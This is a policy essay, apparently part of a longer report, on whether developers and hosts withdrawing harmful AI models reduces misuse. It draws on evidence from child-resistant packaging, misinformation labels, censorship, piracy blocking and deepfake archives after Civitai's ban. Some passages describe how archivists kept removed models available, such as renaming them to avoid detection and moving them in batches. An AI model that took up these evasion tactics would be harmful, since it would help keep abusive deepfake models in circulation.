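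Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 2002 that the caps had reduced aspirin deaths among young children by about a third, after allowing for sales and the longer-term trend. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review, gives a reduction of nearly 45% for fatal medication poisonings in children under five. It also reports that more than half of poisoning cases still involve packaging that meets the standard. This could be because of careless storage, or because so many medicines now come in such packaging.

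Lighters make a better test because researchers asked parents directly. In 1990, Viscusi and a colleague placed child-resistant lighters in 200 households with young children, for a study that the manufacturer BIC commissioned. Parents' perception of the danger fell by 38% and their concern with safety by 37%. But only 5% of the children could work the new lighters, compared with 38% for ordinary ones. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel the safety gain.

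A national rule followed in 1994. In *The Broad Impacts of Disposable Lighter Safety Regulations*, Viscusi and Dalafave (2022) compared injury trends among children under five with those among adults from 1990 to 2019, and estimated that the rule had reduced the children's injuries by 71%. Injuries among those aged 5 to 17 also fell, by 38%. If people had become more careless in general, those injuries should have risen.

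People probably relax when they hear that something has become safer, but a strong enough safeguard outweighs this. A withdrawal that leaves copies in circulation is a much weaker safeguard than the lighter mechanism. In the invented example, attackers would cancel its benefit by succeeding 1.8 times as often, whereas the equivalent factor for the lighters is more than seven. However, most potential victims of a cyberattack will never hear that a particular model has been withdrawn, so the news can't make them relax, whereas every parent who bought a new lighter handled it.

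### When only some models carry a warning

A host that removes one model while leaving thousands of others up is a little like a social media company that labels one false story and leaves the rest unlabeled. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how such labels affect the unlabeled stories.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw a "disputed" tag on half of the false headlines, and the others saw no tags. The tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing tags on some false headlines also raised the average rating of the untagged false ones to 0.229. Both effects are small, and people could easily have missed the tag.

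In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped ones. On these figures, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase the total sharing of false headlines.

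This result is worrying for a host that removes only a few dangerous models, but the experiment made the mistake unusually easy. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, so participants had good reason to think an unstamped headline was more likely to be true. Few people would believe that anyone has checked 75% of the models on Hugging Face for every kind of danger.

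Suppose the clinic thinks a model has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that the host removes every faulty model it checks. If the clinic believes the host checks 75% of models, its estimate falls to 2.7% when it sees that this one is still available. If it believes the host checks 1%, its estimate falls only to 9.9%. So if the clinic believes the host checks 75% of models when it really checks 1%, the clinic underestimates the risk by a factor of nearly four.

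Whether a withdrawal is a reason to trust the remaining models depends on how the host found the one it removed. A scan of every public repository found the five files carrying malware, so the others had also been checked, at least for that kind of malware. Hugging Face's removal of the GLM-5.3 variant gave no reason to trust the models that remained, because similar variants stayed up.

Not every experiment has found the effect. Katherine Clayton and colleagues found in 2019 that "disputed" and "rated false" tags did not change how accurate people thought untagged headlines were. The results may differ because the effect is hard to detect. It was small in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, which used a similarly modest tag and needed more than 5,000 participants to find it.

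The same researchers also tested a remedy. When they also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", people were willing to share only 26.9% of the unstamped false ones, slightly fewer than with no stamps. The share who thought somebody had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16%. A host could do something similar by showing which models it has tested and for what, so that users know a model without a label is unchecked. But people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines, and a small developer whose sound model is still waiting for a test would probably lose users in the same way.

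### When lawmakers lose interest

A withdrawal that prevents some harm could still do more harm than good if it makes a much better measure less likely. Suppose a law requiring tests before release would prevent 50 successful attacks a month across all models, and a withdrawal prevents 4.5. The withdrawal does net harm if it reduces the law's chance of passing by more than nine percentage points.

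In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein looked for this kind of effect in climate policy. They compared a carbon tax with a "nudge", a policy that would sign electricity customers up for green energy unless they opted out. The nudge costs people almost nothing but reduces emissions much less than the tax.

In one of their six experiments, with 802 participants, 45% supported the tax when the only alternative was to do nothing. When they could also choose the nudge, or both policies together, support for the tax fell to 26%. A nudge about retirement savings had no such effect, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A similar pattern appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first, compared with 59% of those who considered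 the nudge first.

The effect was weaker in an experiment with 800 people, where support for the tax fell by about eight percentage points under each of two descriptions of it, and neither fall was statistically significant. All the choices were hypothetical, and a legislature doesn't work like an online survey. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that asking people to focus on their own green behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it.

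The little that is known about reactions to AI withdrawals also suggests that they don't create false reassurance. Senator Blackburn wasn't satisfied when Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, and Alan Woodward responded to the GLM-5.3 takedown by asking for a wider discussion. But both were already paying close attention. A legislator busy with other bills is more likely to be falsely reassured, and the press wouldn't report that legislator's loss of interest.

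Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found that accurate information solved most of the problem. In their last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers explained beforehand how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72%, and support for the nudge was only slightly lower, at 79% instead of 82%. This suggests that a developer can admit the limits of a withdrawal without making it look pointless, since most participants still supported the nudge after learning how little it would do.

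### What an accurate notice would contain

The obvious answer to the charge of false reassurance is for the developer to tell people what the withdrawal has left behind. Four things matter most:

- Which copies remain. The developer should state that downloaded files still work, identify the affected versions and estimate how many people have them. It can give the files' digital fingerprints to hosts privately if it worries that a public list would lead people to the copies.
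- What the copies can do. "Safety concerns" tells a defender almost nothing. "The model can imitate a voice from ten seconds of audio" tells a bank what to prepare for, without helping anyone do it.
- Which defences people still need. The bank should learn explicitly that it must keep phoning its customers.
- Who is monitoring. The developer should admit that it can't see how people use the remaining copies, and name somebody who will collect reports of misuse.

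In the invented example, the developer would add that it expects attempts to fall by about 45%, not to stop. Without such a figure, readers may well assume that attempts will stop entirely. Lighters can pass the American safety test even if up to 15% of the children tested can operate them, yet when the government announced the rule, a newspaper headline called the lighters "Child-Proof".

Software companies already publish notices much like this. A typical vulnerability advisory identifies the affected versions of a program, describes what an attacker could do and recommends an update or a temporary precaution. Readers don't assume the flaw is gone just because the company has stopped distributing the faulty version. The main difference is that users of flawed software can usually install a fix, whereas an AI notice has to focus on what potential targets should do.

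### Whether the notice reaches the people at risk

The FDA treats announcing a recall and checking whether it worked as separate steps. According to the agency's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022), a recall plan covers how far down the supply chain the recall should go, whether the public needs a warning and how thoroughly to check the results. These effectiveness checks establish whether the businesses and others covered by the recall received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the company may have to contact every recipient, a sample or none.

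A developer could do the same with hosts, paying customers and anyone who registered to download the weights. It could ask each of them whether they had read the notice and deleted or restricted their copies, then publish the share that replied. Publishing a response rate of 30% would protect people against false reassurance. The check can't cover anonymous downloads, though, and people who want to use the model for crime have no reason to answer truthfully.

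Even ordinary recalls often miss products that consumers already have. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers had returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with only about 6% of the recalled products they had. Medicine recalls can also be slow to start. A government inspector general found that the FDA's process could be too slow and put consumers at risk, according to Daily Intake, a blog on food and drug regulation.

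One large experiment with a software flaw suggests that direct messages work better than general announcements. After the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in a program that many websites used for encryption, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed some of the operators immediately and others later. About 40% of those emailed immediately installed the fix within eight days, compared with about 27% of those still waiting for the message. The emails helped, but most of the operators who received one had not installed the fix by then.

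Warning people about a withdrawn AI model is harder, because many of those at risk never used it. A hospital that criminals attack with the model isn't on the developer's customer list, and its security staff may not follow AI news. For urgent dangers, the FDA's rules, as published on FindLaw, allow a public warning through either the general news media or specialised channels such as the trade press. A developer could partly solve the problem in a similar way, by sending its notice to the groups through which hospitals and banks already share warnings about attacks. This would reach the people who decide whether to keep a precaution, who can do the most damage if they are falsely reassured.

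Some victims, such as people whose photographs are turned into fake nudes, could do little with an advance warning. Schools and social media companies can do more by keeping their reporting systems running and continuing to look for such images after the model's official page is gone.

The first version of any notice will also go out of date quickly, because new mirrors can appear as fast as they did for WizardLM-2. A list of copies that is accurate on the day of the withdrawal could be badly wrong by the end of the month. Software companies revise their advisories and date each change. A developer that stops updating its notice should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that no new copies have appeared.

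## Whether a withdrawal spreads the model further

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his 12,000-picture survey of the California coast included a picture of her house. Before the suit, people had downloaded that picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the following month more than 420,000 people visited the website. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" in 2005 for when an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

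When somebody withdraws an AI model, the term can cover four reactions:

- More attention: people who had never heard of the model read about it and look for a copy.
- Precautionary downloading: people who use the model, or think they might, save it before it disappears.
- Defiant reposting: people publish copies because they object to the removal, whether or not they want the model.
- Movement to less supervised hosts: users follow the model to a site with weaker rules, where they also find other models.

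Some of these reactions do more damage than others. Most people who save a model as a precaution will never use it to hurt anyone. Reposting matters more, but mainly at first, because another mirror adds little once many exist. Attention is most dangerous when it reaches people who want to do harm and didn't know that the model could help.

### How much new use would cancel the benefit

In the invented example at the start, ending the hosted service stops 45 of the 100 monthly attempts and moves 15 to copies, where the other 40 were already taking place. Those 40 would have to more than double, to 85, for the total to return to 100. If publicity increased them by half, to 60, the total would be 75, a quarter fewer than before.

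Less growth is enough to offset the withdrawal if copies are more dangerous than the hosted service. If attempts succeed 20% of the time with copies and 10% with the service, the withdrawal reduces monthly successes from 14 to 11. The 40 attempts then need to grow only by a factor of 1.375 to bring successes back to 14.

The benefit of withdrawal is easiest to lose when most people already use copies. If 90 of the 100 attempts went through copies before the withdrawal, and a quarter of the other 10 moved to copies afterward, only 7.5 attempts would stop. One widely read news story might be enough to increase the first 90 by about 8%, which would replace the attempts that stopped.

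Attention to a withdrawal usually fades, which limits the harm. If the original use of copies tripled for a month and then returned to 40, there would be 135 attempts in the first month and 55 in the second. The two-month total would be 190, compared with 200 without the withdrawal. But people keep the files they download, so even a brief surge in downloads can make the model permanently harder to remove.

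### Two cases of backfire

In 2007 the organisation that licensed AACS, the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, tried to remove a 16-byte key for decrypting films from the internet. A hobbyist had posted the key on a forum in February. The organisation sent takedown notices in April, and on May 1 the news-sharing site Digg started deleting posts that contained the key. Users filled Digg's front page with it, and that night its founder, Kevin Rose, announced that Digg would stop deleting it. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages on the afternoon of May 1 and nearly 300,000 the next morning.

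This was mostly defiant reposting, since few of those people can have wanted to decrypt a film. It was also unusually easy, because anyone could paste the key into a comment or print it on a T-shirt. The largest version of WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters and takes up about 280 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. People re-uploaded it within hours, but only someone with a fast connection and plenty of storage could join in. Many small image models are closer to the key in how easy they are to share.

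China's block on Instagram, imposed on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, backfired in a less obvious way. In a 2018 article, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts examined how people in mainland China reacted. To keep using Instagram, people there needed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the block by routing traffic through a computer abroad.

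Hobbs and Roberts found no Streisand effect for Instagram itself. In their sample of posts tagged with mainland locations, the average number of daily users fell from 6,368 to 3,376 after the block. But the 53% who remained now had a VPN, which also gave them access to other sites the government had blocked. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China in one day. New Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600%, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, also rose sharply.

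Hobbs and Roberts describe a gateway effect, in which people looking for a way to keep a habit are led to things they hadn't been looking for. An AI host could cause something similar by removing a popular and fairly harmless model, since a user who finds it in an unsupervised archive will also find the archive's worst models. Use of the removed model would fall while use of more dangerous ones grew, and counting only attempts with the removed model would miss that growth.

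They expect the effect to be strongest when the block is sudden, the blocked thing has no good substitute and people face little risk of punishment for getting round the block. Someone who has built a year's work around a particular image generator has much more reason to look for a copy than someone who loses one of many similar chat models and can pick another.

### Why most people don't go looking

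Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had roughly 65 times as many Twitter users per internet user as mainland China. VPNs were already available on the mainland, and the government didn't punish people for using them, but the small cost and bother of getting one still deterred nearly everyone. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, also says that making information harder to reach has big effects on internet users, even when they can still get it.

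Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would seek out what the government had blocked once they could reach it. Their experiment involved 1,800 university students in Beijing, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Free access to the uncensored internet didn't by itself lead students to read politically sensitive news. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, students given only access spent an average of about two minutes browsing the *New York Times*, the American Economic Association reports. Students whom the researchers had also encouraged to read foreign news spent about nine minutes.

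The result is reassuring for anyone who withdraws a model, because it suggests that people who weren't already interested will make little use of a surviving copy. But Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students who were encouraged with temporary incentives kept reading blocked sites after the incentives ended. A week of headlines about a model too dangerous to keep online could encourage people in the same way. The students are also a poor guide to how committed criminals would behave, since criminals don't need encouragement to look for a copy.

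### Blocking one piracy site or many

Research on film piracy comes closer to the choice that AI hosts face, because it compares action against one supplier with action against many. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied three occasions when British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site. Its users visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more, and didn't turn to legal services.

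The providers blocked 19 major sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. This time people who had used the blocked sites pirated less, and after the 2014 block their use of legal subscription services rose by 7% to 12%. They could still have found another pirate site or bought a VPN. But with so many familiar sites gone, some evidently found it easier to pay.

Closing a site can fail in the same way as blocking one. In June 2011 German police shut down kino.to, a large site for pirated films. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert followed the browsing of about 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries. In an early version of their paper, they estimated that kino.to's users cut their piracy by 30% in the first four weeks, while their use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5%. In the published version, they concluded that the shutdown had little overall effect because users quickly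 moved to other pirate sites. The shutdown also left the market split among several sites where one had dominated, so the authorities had no single obvious target for the next raid.

The comparison between film piracy and AI is imperfect because a film fan who gives up on piracy can watch the same film legally, while a criminal who wants a model without safeguards has no legal alternative. Coordinated removal should therefore work better on casual users whose needs a supervised model can meet than on the people a developer most wants to stop.

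### Why successful removals go unnoticed

Lists of Streisand effects include only cases that became famous, so they can't show how often suppression backfires. Google has received copyright requests to remove billions of web addresses from its search results, and hardly anyone could name one of the pages it removed.

Famous cases could make withdrawals seem much more likely to backfire than they are. Suppose hosts remove 1,000 models and 10 of the removals backfire, a failure rate of 1%. If journalists report all 10 failures and only 10 of the 990 successes, half of the reported removals will have backfired. A developer who learned about withdrawals from the news would then greatly overestimate the risk of publicity.

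The same bias affects research that starts from surviving copies. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts between January and March 2026 from a 4chan board where people request and share fake nudes of real women and men. The posts, and the guides they linked to, yielded 1,451 working links to models that their makers described as sexually explicit. Of these links, 98.7% led to one archive, which the researchers don't name. Of the models shared through it, 63% had disappeared from their original platform at least once but remained available.

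That is strong evidence that removed models can stay in use, but 63% isn't a survival rate, because the researchers counted only working links.

### What followed Civitai's ban

Civitai's removal of models of real people in 2025 is the best-documented case for AI. On April 23, the site tightened its content rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that it also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped the people who made it from earning money on it. In May, the site banned models of real people, partly because of new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

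Copying began before the ban. Wang and colleagues found more new listings of harmful image models in April 2025 than in any other month. About 62% of that month's listings were on the archive CivArchive, and 79% of those dated from April 24, the day after the new rules. The surge was more likely a bulk import by archivists than a mass departure of users. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so their makers didn't leave.

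When Civitai announced the ban, it promised the original uploaders a short period before it deleted their models. Users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord to archive the models, and 404 Media reports that their effort intensified after the announcement. They had software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. The grace period gave them more time for this large-scale precautionary downloading. Civitai could have stopped public downloads at once while still letting uploaders retrieve their own files.

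The researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media found about 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, or about a tenth of the deleted models. Others may survive on private computers or other sites, so the true survival rate could be well above that, but the ban clearly didn't multiply the number of models publicly available.

The copies were also harder to find. Their uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name didn't reveal them, and users had to look them up on a separate website. The archivists presumably did this to avoid another deletion, but it also hid the models from anyone who didn't know where to look, which partly served the purpose of Civitai's ban.

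Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads for harmful models on CivArchive, against 1,549 on Civitai. This gap could exist even if withdrawal does not spread models further. CivArchive mostly catalogues files stored on other sites, so its counts may include downloads from before a model's removal. Archivists may also have saved the most popular models first.

#### Demand after the ban

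Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 posts from another part of 4chan between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, guides and other resources for making fake nudes rose briefly in July and August. The researchers suggest that Civitai's ban pushed people to share these resources on the forum instead. The rise came about two months after the ban, so the timing fits this explanation only loosely. Their data also begin on June 9, so the rise can't be compared with earlier months.

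Some users couldn't replace what they had lost. One wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the community had been forced to make new private models of celebrities, and that models of two particular women couldn't be found. Asking other users for images seldom worked either. Medeiros and colleagues counted only 62 replies that fulfilled any of 17,702 requests, though their automated method probably missed some.

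The shortage may also have had a worse consequence, similar to the gateway effect. Most models of real people are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general image generator to one face or style, and training one takes as few as 20 photographs. A user who can no longer download a LoRA of a celebrity may learn to make one, and can then make one of a classmate. In the study, 71 named users went from other activities to posting their own fake images, and 40 of them had previously exchanged posts with people who taught the methods. This doesn't establish that the ban caused anyone to learn, and the researchers could follow only the small minority of users who posted under a name.

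By early 2026 many people had less need for such models. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the fake images and videos on the board they studied showed people who weren't celebrities. Newer video generators can animate a single photograph without a LoRA of the victim. Even if Civitai's ban had eliminated every copy of the models it covered, people could still have used these generators.

#### When a whole site closes

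Suppression also appears at first to have increased the total in the case of MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes. It shut down on May 5, 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for the effect on three other sites. For each site, they combined sections devoted to other kinds of pornography into a "synthetic control", an estimate of how the deepfake section would have developed without these events.

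Deepfake activity exceeded the estimate on all three sites. One site averaged 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. 4chan's board for sexual requests had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86% of its sampled threads opened with a request for fake sexual images. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by 103 a week, while those tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

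An increase this large is hard to explain simply by users moving from MrDeepfakes to other sites. MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over several years, an average of well under 200 a week, so its users would have had to post far more often after moving. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law redistributed activity without suppressing it.

The study can't separate the effects of the law from those of the closure, and better technology may account for much of the growth. Wan, an open video generator released in February 2025, produced two-thirds of the videos that Cui and colleagues later found on the same 4chan board. Improvements like that would increase deepfakes without affecting the other kinds of pornography in the synthetic control. On the site with 737 extra posts, the rise began in March, well before either event. The results are good evidence that the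 trade continued after one site closed, but weaker evidence that the closure made it grow.

### Quiet, public and coordinated removal

A developer or host can remove a model without announcing it, or announce the removal and its reasons. Either way, the developer or host can also arrange for several hosts to act together.

Removing a model quietly limits attention and gives nobody a reason to repost it in protest. But it loses most of the expressive effect and leaves potential victims without a warning. It also works badly for a model as popular as Stable Diffusion 1.5, because too many people notice that the page is gone.

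Gradual removal can also attract little attention. The Chinese government slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned users off it without giving them a sudden reason to get a VPN. This tactic suits a hosted service, but slowly restricting a downloadable file, as Civitai did, gives people time to save it.

Public removal, by contrast, can shift norms, warn people and put hosts on notice, but it also draws attention to the model. The risk depends on what the public already knows. Announcing the removal of a famous model whose abuse has been in the news for a year reveals little, but announcing the removal of an obscure model recently found to be good at fraud might show criminals which model to use.

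In a coordinated removal, the developer privately gives several hosts the files' digital fingerprints, and the hosts all delete their copies at an agreed hour. The developer explains the decision afterwards, when curious readers will find far fewer copies to download. Software companies similarly keep a security flaw secret until a fix is ready.

Hosts could have coordinated after Civitai's ban. Wang and colleagues traced thousands of CivArchive's mirrored files to 942 Hugging Face collections uploaded by only 424 accounts. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' fingerprints, and a reporter used their data to find the copies. Hugging Face could have done the same. Some of its executives had publicly called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025)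 reports that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests.

A shared list also has dangers. When more people know about a removal in advance, it is more likely that someone will leak the date and start a rush to download the model. If the developer lists a harmless model by mistake, every host will remove it at once, so its maker needs a quick way to appeal. Some archives will also refuse to take part. CivArchive publishes no takedown procedure, although it would lose many of its files if the hosts that store them cooperated.

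The best choice depends on how many copies exist and how hard the model is to run:

| | Runs on a home computer | Needs expensive hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Coordinate quietly, and explain once the copies are down | Coordinate with companies that could run it, and explain at the same time |
| Many copies | Explain publicly, and warn likely targets first | Explain publicly, and ask companies to stop running it |

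Silence about a withdrawal is most valuable when the model has few copies and runs on an ordinary computer, because the hosts may still be able to remove nearly every copy and anyone who reads about the model could use it. The silence should be brief. If the hosts haven't contained the model within a few days, warning potential victims is more important than secrecy.

When a model has few copies but needs expensive hardware, publicity is less risky because most people who download it can't run it. The developer should concentrate on companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models, such as OctoAI, which sold access to WizardLM-2.

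People whose computers can't run a model can still get its output from others. Cui and colleagues note that image generators such as SDXL need about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Wan 2.1 needs 24, more than many users have. Wan still dominated the videos on the board because people with good computers made them for people without. The most prolific producer there posted 780 fake images and videos. A developer should consider both how many people could run the model themselves and how many could use it through somebody else.

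If copies are already everywhere, quietly removing the model protects very little, and the remaining case for a withdrawal rests mostly on what people learn from it. The direct benefit is so small that publicity can cancel it, as the 8% example shows. Before announcing anything, the developer should brief the banks, schools or hospitals that the model threatens, so that they hear about the danger before the people the announcement might attract.
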